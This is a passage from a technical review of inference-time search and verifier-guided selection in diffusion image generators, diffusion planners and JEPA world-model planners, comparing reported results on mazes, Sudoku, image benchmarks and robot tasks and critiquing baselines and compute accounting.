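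Search can also make up for a smaller model. Ma and colleagues report that the smaller text-to-image model PixArt-Σ with search outperforms FLUX without search, using about a tenth of the computation. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because PixArt-Σ already had a higher Gemini grade than FLUX before search (84.67 against 84.29), but search did raise its CLIPScore and ImageReward to FLUX's level. On ImageNet, a medium-sized SiT with search beat SiT-XL at small compute budgets, but the smallest SiT started too far behind to catch up.

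A simple rule can correct a scoring error that experimenters already know about. In *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing*, Yu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) predict after six denoising steps which region of a photograph an edit will change, then ask a vision-language model whether it is the right region. The model sometimes gave high scores to candidates that would change nothing. The researchers therefore set the score to zero whenever the predicted region is empty, which fixes only that failure.

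### The same verifiers on a different kind of generator

If the verifier causes the exploitation, the same problem should appear when a different kind of model generates the pictures. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, searched with Infinity, a 2-billion-parameter model that builds a picture from discrete tokens at 13 successive resolutions. Beam search suits this design because the program can complete each partial picture in several ways to score it, and reuse the computation for the resolutions these versions share. Evaluating 195 pictures took 1,365 forward passes, compared with 2,535 without this reuse.

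Verifier hacking recurred when the aesthetic predictor was the verifier. With 390 pictures, beam search raised the aesthetic score from 6.06 to 7.75, almost three times the gain with FLUX, but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67. Scores that the search did not optimise rose when the verifier suited the task. On GenEval, which checks the objects in a picture and their number, colour and position, the share of correct pictures rose from 67% to 83%.

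Riise and colleagues conclude that discrete models are inherently better suited to search, because Infinity beats the six-times-larger FLUX in every T2I-CompBench category when both use search. But their FLUX figures come from search with the ensemble, which was not the best verifier for FLUX, while their Infinity figures come from search with LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter language model that can read images. Combining their results with those of Ma and colleagues also allows a comparison in which both models use ImageReward as the verifier.

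| Category | FLUX, no search | FLUX, 64 pictures | Infinity, no search | Infinity, 195 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Shape | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Texture | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Number | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Complex scenes | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

FLUX is now ahead on position and number, and the two tie on shape. Infinity still gains more from search in five of the six categories, but its search covers three times as many images and it often starts from a lower score. Much of its reported lead on position and number came from the stronger verifier.

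Riise and colleagues also generated 500 pictures per prompt and found that, for all three simple verifiers, the best score among k pictures grows roughly with log k. This finding is about the verifiers' scores, not how much the pictures improve.

### Selecting at every denoising step

Feynman–Kac steering, which Singhal and colleagues introduced in 2025, selects among pictures during denoising. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a particle method. The method denoises a population of pictures together and at intervals gives each one a weight, called a potential, based on a reward. It then resamples the population by weight, so pictures with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to be discarded. Parallel energy minimisation does much the same for puzzles, but its weights come from the model's own energy. Other researchers apply tree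 search to diffusion models that generate plans.

Selecting at every denoising step can push the output much further from the model's own distribution than best-of-N does with the same computation. With an 18-step sampler, 576 function evaluations can generate 32 complete pictures, and choosing the best one shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of 2.5. The same 576 evaluations can instead test 32 independent candidates at each of the 18 steps. Choosing the best at every step shifts the distribution of the noise sequence by 18 times as much, or 45. The distribution of finished pictures may shift by less than that, but there is much less assurance that selection returns only pictures the model might well have produced.

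*Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how to divide a compute budget among denoising steps. It used two deliberately simple verifiers, average brightness and compressed file size. With the largest budget on EDM, a class-conditional sampler, brightness reached 0.9988. If the scale runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, those pictures were almost blank. The paper reports no independent measure alongside these scores, so the experiment tests how efficiently a search can raise a score, not whether the pictures improve.

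The question of efficiency has a neat answer. Cao and colleagues show that, when the noise added at each step is small, choosing the best of K candidates at step t raises the expected score by about

σ_t × a_K

where σ_t measures how strongly the score responds to the noise at that step and a_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. The values of a_K for one, two, four and eight candidates are 0, 0.56, 1.03 and 1.42, so each doubling brings a little less. The best allocation gives the next candidate to whichever step would gain most from it. For example, with two steps of sensitivity 3 and 1 and eight candidates in all, an even split gains 4.12, while six candidates for the sensitive step and two for the other gain 4.37.

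The GAINS algorithm measures the sensitivity of each denoising step on a few calibration runs, uses the results to plan the search budget, and adjusts the plan during each run. The sensitive steps came early in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and in the middle for EDM. GAINS matched the scores of an even allocation with 20% to 50% fewer evaluations. The evidence is good on EDM, where GAINS reached a brightness of 0.989 with 144 search iterations, compared with 0.979 for the even allocation with 288. On Stable Diffusion, the improvements in brightness were less than two standard errors at every budget. If the verifier is flawed, a more efficient search also reaches the flawed pictures sooner.

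### Counting the verifier's time

Selecting at intermediate steps requires many calls to the verifier. The usual count of function evaluations excludes these calls, which can be slow. In tests by Riise and colleagues, Infinity took 800 milliseconds to generate a picture, while the verifiers ImageReward and LLaVA-OneVision took 25 and 500 milliseconds per picture, respectively.

Rawal and colleagues therefore compared search methods by elapsed time, allowing up to 300 seconds per prompt. They selected pictures with Qwen2.5-VL, another language model that reads images, and evaluated them with separate measures from three benchmarks. One method, a breadth-first search, resamples a population of partly denoised pictures, as Feynman–Kac steering does. On the smallest generator, it did slightly better than best-of-N at large budgets when they measured the budget in function evaluations, but worse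 when they measured it in seconds.

Averaged over all time budgets, best-of-N beat breadth-first, depth-first and zero-order search on all three benchmarks and with all three generators. On GenAI-Bench with FLUX, it averaged 0.60, against 0.44 for breadth-first, 0.51 for depth-first and 0.57 for zero-order search. With the two larger generators, the guided methods' scores barely changed as the time budget grew. Part of best-of-N's lead may come from a change to the sampler. FLUX normally denoises without randomness, so copies of a partly denoised picture would all turn out the same. Rawal and colleagues therefore added noise during sampling for the guided methods, which can reduce quality somewhat, but kept the original sampler for best-of-N.

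The paper's own method, Flash-BoN, uses less compute per candidate. It produces rough drafts by skipping some of the network's layers and extrapolating others from their values at earlier denoising steps. The verifier picks the best draft, and only that one goes through the remaining denoising at full quality. With FLUX, this raised the GenAI-Bench average from 0.60 to 0.68, and the lead over best-of-N grew with the time budget. On the benchmarks' measures, using more compute for independent candidates continued to help in the range tested.

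Rawal and colleagues attribute better final scores to more varied candidates, because methods with more varied pools scored higher (a correlation of 0.75). But their measure of variety tends to rise with the number of pictures in the pool, so the correlation can't separate the effect of variety from that of pool size. The correlation is compatible with the loss of variety on ImageNet, because a varied pool gives the verifier more to choose from, but the pictures it chooses can still be alike.

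### When the verifier runs out of distinctions

A search can also level off because the verifier no longer distinguishes between good candidates. When Rawal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL to grade drafts from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts ended with a tie for the highest grade. For about 30% of prompts, at least 20 drafts shared it. The choice among tied drafts is arbitrary, so additional candidates help little even if some of them are better.

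Their remedy is to compare drafts in pairs. The program discards the lower-graded half and has the verifier compare neighbours in the ranking. It updates the drafts' ratings with the Elo system used in chess, discards half of them again and runs a full tournament among the rest. On 100 prompts, selection improved with more comparisons per draft. A finer verifier may therefore remove a plateau in best-of-N without any change to the generator.

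The levelling-off was more worrying when ImageReward was the verifier for Wan2.1, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.331 to about 1.22 within the first batch of eight candidates, then stayed flat for the rest of the 300 seconds. In the examples that Rawal and colleagues show, the chosen pictures drift towards one narrow style whatever the prompt. They suspect over-optimisation, in which the search finds a small group of pictures that all get nearly the same high score from ImageReward.

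The examples support this suspicion better than the curve does. Both values on the curve are the verifier's own scores, and a flat score means that later candidates add almost no selection pressure, so most of the damage must have happened among the first eight. Rawal and colleagues also point out that ImageReward improved by 270%, far more than other verifiers did on their own scores, but a baseline close to zero inflates that percentage. ImageReward also doesn't always saturate so early. In the Infinity experiments with random search, its score kept rising slowly, from 1.41 with 54 images to 1.48 with 195 and 1.52 with 390.

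Verifiers based on Qwen2.5-VL produced smaller but broader gains on the same generator. The ImageReward score of the pictures they chose rose gradually throughout the 300 seconds. Every evaluation measure improved, by 6% to 14%, although none had guided the search.

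## Diffusion models that search for plans

Diffusion models can also generate paths, robot trajectories and puzzle solutions, which a program can check more exactly than it can a picture.

### Denoising a whole plan at once

Diffuser, a planner from 2022, treats an entire plan as one array of numbers:

x = [ s₀ s₁ … s_T ; a₀ a₁ … a_T ]

Here s_t is the state at time t, such as a robot's position, and a_t is the action. Diffuser denoises all the time steps together, much as an image model denoises all the pixels together. Each denoising step adjusts the start, middle and end of the plan to fit one another, so Diffuser avoids the errors that build up when a planner predicts one state after another.

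The diffusion model learns only what recorded trajectories look like. To steer it towards a goal, Diffuser adds a guidance function J(x), which estimates how well a plan does the task, and samples approximately from

p̃(x) ∝ p(x) exp(J(x))

This is the same as subtracting J(x) from the plan's energy. The combined energy is low for plans that both resemble the recorded ones and score well on the task.

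### Why more steps or samples add little

As with images, extra denoising steps soon stop helping. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* that their maze planner stopped improving at 16 steps.

Independent sampling is also inefficient for long plans, because every segment has to be right in the same sample. Suppose a plan has five segments and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. Only 0.24% of complete plans would be right, so best-of-N would need about 412 plans, or 2,060 segments, on average to find a correct one. A search that could check each segment before continuing would need about 17 segments.

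In *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning*, Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that sampling more plans independently helped Diffuser little. Choosing the best of many plans, instead of generating just one, raised its rate of reaching the goal from 0% to 4% on the largest of three mazes and from 58% to 60% on the medium one.

Adding sampling steps can keep improving results for longer when the steps do more than remove noise. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026) assembles long plans from overlapping short ones, and its success on a robot drawer task rose with the number of sampling steps. The paper's hypothesis is that each step also passes information between neighbouring pieces, so that their ends meet. However, *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) found that repeating the denoising steps in a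 toy task helped less as plans got longer. In one test with long plans, discarding poor candidates along the way raised success to 100% and took about 5% more time.

### Training an energy to rank wrong answers

*VFScale* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), first published as T-SCEND, uses the diffusion model's own energy to choose among candidates. It builds on the training method of IRED, the puzzle solver with ten energy landscapes. The team trained on mazes of up to 6 × 6 cells and on IRED's Sudoku boards, then tested on 15 × 15 mazes and IRED's harder Sudokus. A maze counts as solved only if an unbroken path joins the start to the target without crossing a wall.

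With IRED's original training, best-of-N hardly helped on the mazes. Sampling one candidate solved 6.3% of them, and choosing the lowest-energy candidate from 161 solved 10.9%. IRED's contrastive loss doesn't constrain which of two wrong answers gets the lower energy, so a bad answer can have a lower energy than a nearly correct one.

VFScale adds a loss that orders the wrong answers too. The program makes two corrupted copies of a correct answer, one further from it than the other. It then fits a straight line to the three energies, plotted against squared distance from the correct answer, and computes

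ranking loss = max(0, γ − k) + Σ (E_i − Ê_i)²

where k is the slope of the line, γ is the smallest slope allowed without a penalty, and Ê_i is the energy the line predicts for answer i. Suppose the squared distances are 0, 1 and 2 and γ is 1. Energies of 1, 3 and 5 lie on a line of slope 2, so the loss is zero. If the two wrong answers swap energies, giving 1, 5 and 3, the slope falls to 1 and the loss is 6.

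A second loss, which Zhang, Pan and colleagues call KL regularisation, trains the sampler to reach low energies while keeping its answers varied. The image model TEM uses a similar loss term.

In the original model, energy and distance from the solution put 73% of candidate pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The ranking loss raised this to 84%. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with different numbers of candidates. The hybrid tree search in the last row, described below, uses the same number of function evaluations as best-of-N.

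| Training and selection | Mazes, 1 | Mazes, 11 | Mazes, 41 | Mazes, 161 | Sudoku, 1 | Sudoku, 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, lowest energy | 6.3 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 28.1 |
| Original, oracle | 6.3 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 17.2 | 8.6 | 29.7 |
| Variety loss only, lowest energy | 25.0 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 60.9 | 11.7 | 41.4 |
| Variety loss only, oracle | 25.0 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 74.2 | 10.9 | 42.2 |
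| Both losses, lowest energy | 26.6 | 58.6 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 7.0 | 39.1 |
| Both losses, hybrid tree search | 26.6 | 64.1 | 79.7 | 88.3 | 7.0 | 43.0 |

Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each test used 128 problems. Differences of a few points may therefore be due to chance.

The Sudoku baseline is much weaker than the published IRED. Du and colleagues reported 62.1% on harder boards from the same collection, while this baseline solves 8.6% with one sample per board. A difference in scoring may explain part of the gap, since the baseline gets 66.5% of individual entries right. The comparison between training methods still holds within these experiments, but the final 43.0% does not show an improvement over the published IRED.

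### Missing candidates and wrong rankings

The oracle rows show why maze solving fails with the original training and 161 candidates. In about 6% of cases, at least one candidate is correct, but selection by energy picks a wrong one. In another 83%, no candidate is correct, so better ranking could not help.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues mainly blame the inconsistent ranking, but their oracle results suggest that a lack of good candidates is the larger problem. A better energy function can help with both, because its gradient is also used to generate the candidates. Adding only the ranking loss raised the single-sample success rate on the mazes from 6.3% to 28.1%, without any selection among candidates.

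On the mazes, ranking matters more once the variety loss has improved the candidates. With 161 candidates, oracle selection then beats selection by energy by 13 points. Adding the ranking loss raises selection by energy from 60.9% to 70.3%, which would close most of that gap if the candidates stayed equally good. Best-of-N with both losses has no oracle result, so the cause of the remaining failures is unclear.

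On Sudoku, ranking candidates by energy already works almost as well as ranking them with the oracle, with a gap of at most two points at the largest budget. The variety loss alone raises the success rate from 28.1% to 41.4%, while the ranking loss alone raises it only to 30.5%. Combining the two does slightly worse than the variety loss alone. Measuring the oracle gap first could have predicted which loss would help.

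The oracle's success rate also levels off much sooner than it would if all mazes were equally hard. With the variety loss, eleven samples included a solution for 50.8% of the mazes. If every maze had the same 25% chance of being solved by one sample, the figure would be 96%. Successes must be concentrated on the easier mazes, while the model almost never solves the hardest ones, however many samples it draws.

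### Searching while the answer is still noisy

The hybrid tree search produces better candidates by choosing among them before they are finished. It first denoises N candidates independently to an intermediate noise level and keeps the one with the lowest energy. From there it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which gives more attention to promising branches but keeps testing others. It selects the branch with the highest value of

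Q + c √(ln N_parent / n)

where Q is the branch's value, n is the number of visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to the branch above, and c sets the weight of exploration. The program extends the branch in several ways using different random noise, quickly completes one of them, and uses the negative energy of the result to update the branches above. After N rounds it takes the best next step and repeats the process.

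Over ten random seeds, the hybrid search solved 67.3% of the mazes with N = 11, 73.4% with 21, 79.5% with 41 and 84.2% with 81. Each near-doubling of the budget removed about a fifth of the remaining failures. Best-of-N's success rate rose only from 62.0% to 68.4% over the same range, and its last two doublings each removed 3% to 5% of the remaining failures. The hybrid search took up to 31% longer for the same number of function evaluations, because the rounds of a tree search are harder to run in parallel.

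Tree search from the first denoising step worked much worse on Sudoku, solving only 13.3% of puzzles at the largest budget. Zhang, Pan and colleagues measured how well the energy ranked candidates at each of the ten noise levels. Its rank correlation with true quality was 0.48 for clean candidates but negative at the two noisiest levels. Choosing by energy that early would tend to favour the worse candidates, which is a good reason to delay the choice.

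### When an exact checker is a poor guide

Zhang, Pan and colleagues also tried replacing the energy in the hybrid search with either the true distance from the solution or a checker that gives 1 to a correctly solved maze and 0 to any other. With N = 81, the search solved 83.6% of the mazes using the true distance, 82.0% using the energy and 67.2% using the checker.

The checker is always correct, but it gives the same score to a path with one gap and to a random scribble, so it can't be used to compare branches until the search finds a complete solution. In practice, the energy could guide the search and the checker could determine when to stop. The energy and the true distance, which requires knowing the answer, performed almost equally well, which suggests that better ranking would add little to this search.

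Choosing candidates with a separately trained verifier worked much worse than choosing them by energy. The verifier predicted the share of correct cells in a maze, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the true share. Yet best-of-N with this verifier solved 35.2% of the mazes with 11 candidates and 32.0% with 81, compared with 58.6% and 65.6% for the energy. A 15 × 15 maze has 961 grid entries, including walls, so a path with one wrong entry is 99.9% accurate and still fails. A verifier whose predictions correlate highly with accuracy across good and bad answers may therefore still be unable to tell the best few apart.

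### A tree of partly denoised plans

Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion (MCTD), by Yoon and colleagues, divides a plan into segments and builds a search tree from them. It uses Diffusion Forcing, an earlier kind of diffusion planner that can give different parts of a plan different noise levels. MCTD removes noise from the early segments first, so it can settle them while the later ones are still noisy.

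Each branch adds a segment to the plan using one of five guidance strengths. Strong guidance steers the segment toward the goal, while no guidance lets it imitate the recorded trajectories, which may lead around an obstacle. The program then skips denoising steps to produce a rough version of the rest of the plan, scores the full plan, and passes the score back up the tree. It stops when it finds a successful plan.

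The table shows the percentage of successful runs. The last column is for a simulated four-legged robot called an ant, and the other columns are for a simulated point-like robot. Random search used about as many denoising steps as MCTD.

| Planner | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze | Giant maze, ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 58 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffuser with random search | 60 | 34 | 4 | 4 |
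| Diffusion Forcing | 65 | 74 | 50 | 24 |
| MCTD | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 |

These results are strong evidence that MCTD works on the mazes, but the comparison with random search exaggerates the benefit of the tree, because random search uses Diffuser while MCTD uses Diffusion Forcing, a better model. If Diffusion Forcing had a 50% chance of solving each problem in the giant maze, at least one of seven independent plans would succeed 99% of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, since Diffusion Forcing's failures probably cluster on the hardest routes, as VFScale's do. Even so, best-of-N with Diffusion Forcing would have been a fairer baseline.

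An ablation on the giant maze gives better evidence. Settling early segments first achieved 34% alone, tree search alone achieved 18%, and combining them achieved 100%. Being able to return to an earlier branch also matters. A greedy search that kept only the best candidate at each branching point never solved the maze, whether it tried 5 candidates or 20.

The size of the segments affects how much search a plan needs. On the large maze, a single segment gave 80% success in 11 seconds, and five segments gave 100% in 65 seconds. Twenty segments gave 92% in 131 seconds, and the search used its full budget of 500 rounds. A lower success rate at a fixed budget may therefore mean only that the tree is too deep to explore within that budget.

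More search did not solve every task. MCTD's success rate was 0% when a robot arm had to move three cubes, and replanning during the task raised it to only 6%. Replacing the controller that carries out the plan with one trained only on single cubes raised the rate to 40%. Many failures therefore came from carrying out the plan, and a larger search budget can't fix those.

MCTD is also slow. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that MCTD takes 8 to 10 times as long as Diffuser on medium mazes and 30 to 40 times as long on giant ones. The paper's faster version explores several branches in parallel and temporarily penalizes branches already chosen in the same batch. It also plans with only every H-th state, which shortens the tree. With five choices per segment, going from six segments to three would reduce the number of possible combinations from 15,625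 to 125.

Together these changes make planning up to 100 times faster with similar or better success. Part of the speed-up comes from running work in parallel, which saves time but not computation. The coarser plans also require a newly trained diffusion model and a controller that can fill in the missing states.

### Local steps and global search

Zhang, Lin and colleagues combine small improvements to each plan with a search over many plans. Their verifier uses the true layout of the maze. For each point i of a plan that lies inside a wall, it computes the distance L_i to the nearest edge of the wall, and L_i is zero elsewhere. The whole plan gets the score f = exp(−Σ L_i²). The combined energy, with λ setting the verifier's weight, is

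E_joint(x) = E(x) − λ log f(x) = E(x) + λ Σ L_i²

At each noise level, the program takes several Langevin steps on an approximation of this energy. In practice, it denoises the plan slightly, moves it in the direction that improves the verifier's score, and adds the noise back. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that this procedure becomes equivalent to Langevin dynamics as the number of denoising steps approaches infinity.

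These local steps can move a path out of a wall but rarely lead to a completely different route, so the global search works with several plans. Breadth-first search resamples the partly denoised plans by score, as it does with images. Depth-first search follows one plan until its score falls below a threshold, then adds noise to return the plan to an earlier noise level and denoises it again.

With both kinds of search, success rose above 90% on the giant maze and on a larger one called Ultra. Breadth-first and depth-first search both needed less computation than best-of-N. These success rates each come from just over 40 sampled routes between one start and one goal, so they can't be compared directly with MCTD's averages. At 90% success, the sampling error is about 5 points.

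Even this verifier is only an approximate test of success. If one point lies just before a thin wall and the next just behind it, both score perfectly although the robot cannot move between them. The recorded trajectories contain no such jumps, so the diffusion model's own energy should discourage them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that maximising the verifier's score alone did not produce successful plans.

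### Undoing an early mistake

A search that selects among noisy plans can discard a good plan before it is fully denoised. Jeon and Tao (2026) argue in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* that a search that only moves from noisy to clean cannot recover from this mistake, so they let the sampler move in both directions.

Jeon and Tao's method weights most moves between noise levels by a verifier's estimates of the finished plan's quality. The move between the last noisy level and the clean plan depends only on the exact final score r(x). They prove that, in the long run, clean plans appear in proportion to r(x)p(x), even if the intermediate estimates are wrong. Poor estimates can only slow the process. In their multi-robot planning experiments, success rose with the compute budget.

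The proof requires the final score to be exact and the noising and denoising steps to match. If the final score comes from a flawed network, the sampler will converge to whatever that network scores highly.

### Adversarial examples for the verifier

The danger is greater when the search follows the verifier's gradient, because small changes to an input can fool a neural network. Zhang, Lin and colleagues warn that simple gradient steps can produce adversarial examples, inputs that score highly without having the property the verifier is meant to detect. Adding the noise back after each step helps, because the next denoising step pulls the sample towards realistic data. The researchers warn that someone could use their search to attack verifiers, though the adversarial examples it finds could also help train more robust verifiers.

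They tested a remedy on images, where the verifier is a learned classifier. In one version, the same classifier supplied the gradient and chose the best candidate. In the other, one classifier supplied the gradient and another chose the candidate. A third classifier measured how many of the chosen images belonged to the requested class.

| Candidates | One classifier | Two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
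| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% |

Accuracy still rose with one classifier, so this is not exploitation in the strict sense. But the advantage of using two grew from 4 to 13 points as the number of candidates increased, and four candidates with two classifiers did better than eight with one. With a single classifier, the gradient steps can alter an image so that it wrongly gets a high score, and the same error then affects the final selection. A second classifier is less likely to score that image wrongly too.

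## Search budgets in latent planning

A latent planner searches over actions alone and has to run its predictor to predict where each sequence would lead, whereas a diffusion planner generates states and actions together, so every sample is already a complete plan. How much compute a latent planner uses depends on how many action sequences it tries, how many times it refines them, how far ahead it looks and how often it replans.

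### One planning cycle

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe LeWM, a small JEPA model with about 15 million parameters. Its latent state has 192 numbers, and each prediction covers a block of five consecutive actions.

The program plans by rolling out sequences of five blocks, scoring each sequence by how far its final latent state is from the goal, and using the scores to refine the next proposals.

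A five-block plan covers 25 actions. LeWM executes all 25 before taking a new image and replanning, whereas *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes planners that execute only the first step of each plan.

This work follows two earlier projects. *DINO-WM* (2024) planned with image features from DINOv2, an existing vision network. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a planner on 62 hours of robot recordings and used it to handle objects in new surroundings. The researchers supplied subgoals, which split a long task into shorter searches.

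### The cross-entropy method step by step

LeWM refines its proposals with CEM. On Push-T, a simulated task in which a small disc has to push a T-shaped block into a target position, the procedure is:

1. Give every number in the plan a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 300 plans from these distributions.
3. Roll each plan forward and compute its distance from the goal.
4. Keep the 30 plans with the smallest distances, known as the elites.
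5. Set the mean and variance of each distribution to those of the elites, and return to step 2.

After 30 rounds, the mean of the last distribution becomes the plan. An action in Push-T is two numbers, so CEM searches over 50 numbers at once. It searches over 125 for a simulated robot arm whose actions are five numbers each. Maes and colleagues note that CEM may miss the best plan and becomes harder to use as the number of dimensions grows.

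More rounds eventually stop helping because each one narrows the distributions. Suppose a plan is a single number and the cost keeps falling as that number increases. The best 10% of draws from a normal distribution lie on average 1.75 standard deviations above its mean, and their own standard deviation is only 0.41 times as large. Measured in initial standard deviations, the mean therefore moves by 1.75 in the first round and reaches 2.48 after two rounds and 2.95 after five. Its limit is

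1.755 / (1 − 0.411) = 2.98

so a plan four standard deviations from the start stays out of reach however many rounds CEM runs. With 50 numbers the distributions narrow more slowly, but they still narrow. A restart or a wider initial distribution could reach such a plan.

### What a plan costs

With N candidates, I rounds and a horizon of H model steps, CEM makes N × I × H predictions. The Push-T setting needs

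300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000

predicted transitions per plan. On its other three tasks LeWM uses ten rounds, which makes 15,000. The replanning rate multiplies this cost. A planner that carries out all five blocks spends 9,000 predictions per block, and one that replans after every block spends 45,000.

The waiting time depends mainly on the 30 × 5 = 150 predictor calls that must run in sequence, and on how long each call takes for 300 candidates.

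In *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed this setting on Jetson Thor, a processor for robots. One plan took 0.15 seconds with LeWM, 19 seconds with DINO-WM and 28 seconds with JEPA-WM, a model from Terver and colleagues' *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2026). The two slower models represent each image as 256 patches, while LeWM uses a single vector. On another processor, the predictor accounted for 93% of planning time for LeWM and 99.9% for the other two.

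The slower models did not plan better, so the compute a prediction takes is a poor guide to how useful it is for planning. On Push-T, ordinary CEM succeeded in about 87% of episodes with LeWM, 65% with DINO-WM and 63% with JEPA-WM.

Zhu and colleagues hold the budget fixed, so they don't report how success changes with compute. But their energy-saving method gives a hint about the value of extra candidates. It correlates groups of candidates so that a special chip can reuse earlier calculations. When they imposed a strong correlation (0.8) in every round, the median final distance from the goal rose by 22%. When they introduced correlation only in later rounds, the success rate differed from ordinary CEM's by −3.5 to +2.0 percentage points across six tests, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Independent candidates therefore matter most while the distributions are still wide.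 A planner could probably use fewer of them in the late rounds, though nobody tested this directly.

### Gradient descent through the predictor

A planner can also use the gradient of the cost to improve its plans. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) describes the basic procedure, in which the planner draws several starting plans at random, then takes a series of gradient steps on each one separately. Each step rolls the plan forward, differentiates the cost back through all the predictions and adjusts the actions to reduce the cost.

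For one starting plan, 30 gradient steps with a horizon of five take 150 predictions. With the backward passes, this takes about as much compute as 300 to 450 predictions, which is 100 to 150 times less than the CEM setting. But a single descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum, and trying many starts eliminates the saving. A hundred starts with 90 steps each need 9,000 rollouts, as many as CEM, and each rollout also needs a backward pass.

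Zhu and colleagues write that researchers often prefer CEM because it does better on navigation and on tasks with physical contact, citing DINO-WM and Terver and colleagues. The 2020 paper's method also takes gradient steps on the candidates within each CEM round.

### Where more search stopped helping

Many comparisons of JEPA planners use one fixed search budget, and experiments that vary the search are rarer. Maes and colleagues took their CEM settings from DINO-WM, and later papers kept the same 300 candidates and 30 elites. Researchers also try to raise success in other ways, such as training the predictor adversarially or changing the latent representation. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) changes the representation using physical measurements.

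*CEM-GD* (2021), an older paper that did not use a JEPA model, shows how much the plateau depends on the task. CEM stopped improving at around 500 samples when swinging up a pole on a cart or pushing an object. On two harder tasks, making a robot run and making a humanoid stand up, it did much worse with 500 samples than with 5,000. On those harder tasks, 50 samples with gradient steps did better than 5,000 without them.

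*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) compares several optimisers for gradient descent in a latent space. With Adam, a standard optimiser, the mean success rate on four tasks was 93.0% after 20 steps and 92.5% after 40. Success rose by two points on one task and fell by four on another. If each task had 50 episodes, as the even percentages suggest, the difference in the mean is one episode out of 200. Ten steps of L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the cost function, reached 96.5%. Changing the optimiser helped more than doubling the steps, although one L-BFGS step can require several evaluations of the cost function.

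*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It starts from H-JEPA, a three-level planner whose upper levels choose subgoals and whose lowest level chooses actions. H-JEPA takes up to 90 gradient steps at each level. Its main test is AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze.

At 720 moments during these runs, the researchers executed the plans that H-JEPA had found after different numbers of gradient steps and measured how far the robot ended up from its current subgoal in the latent space. This actual error was 25.3 without any gradient steps, 23.0 after ten, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, to about 6.7 at the end. The actual error levels off at around ten steps, and most of the apparent progress after that exists only in the predictions. The slight rise between 30 and 90 steps would count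 as exploitation if it held up in further runs.

More candidates did not help H-JEPA either. With 100 candidates at the lowest level, three runs on the same 50 maze tasks succeeded on 68%, 80% and 68% of them, an average of 72%. Three more runs with 500 candidates at that level averaged 70%. Yet for 92% of the tasks, at least one of the first three runs succeeded, so the search could find good plans for most tasks.

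That 92% is an oracle result, because it counts the best of three complete attempts in the maze. The planner has to choose a plan before it acts, and its predictions did not help it choose among plans that gradient descent had already optimised. A larger pool therefore gives it more good plans but no better way to recognise them. Among eight optimised plans, the one with the lowest predicted error was actually the best in 12.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

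### A better starting point for the search

CriticJEPA replaces H-JEPA's random starting plans with learned ones. At each level, a generator trained on recorded trajectories proposes action sequences that suit the current state and goal. The unchanged predictor then picks one. Optionally, the planner first takes a few gradient steps on every proposal, with a penalty for moving far from it:

C(a) + (λ/d) ‖a − a₀‖²

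Here C(a) is the usual latent cost, a₀ is the original proposal, d is the number of values in the plan and λ is 0.1. The final choice uses C(a) alone.

The table shows success on AntMaze, averaged over three separately trained world models. The three candidate counts are for the lowest, middle and top levels. A TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations.

| Planner | Candidates | Gradient steps | TFLOPs per episode | Success |
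|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA | 100 / 100 / 400 | up to 90 | 131.0 | 67.6% |
| Single learned proposal | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 44.7% |
| CriticJEPA | 8 / 8 / 16 | 0 | 0.36 | 68.7% |
| CriticJEPA | 100 / 100 / 200 | 0 | 1.62 | 78.7% |
| CriticJEPA | 25 / 25 / 100 | 2 | 2.51 | 88.2% |
| CriticJEPA | 25 / 25 / 100 | 5 | 5.11 | 89.1% |
| CriticJEPA | 50 / 50 / 200 | 5 | 9.97 | 90.9% |
| CriticJEPA | 50 / 50 / 200 | 10 | 18.63 | 89.8% |

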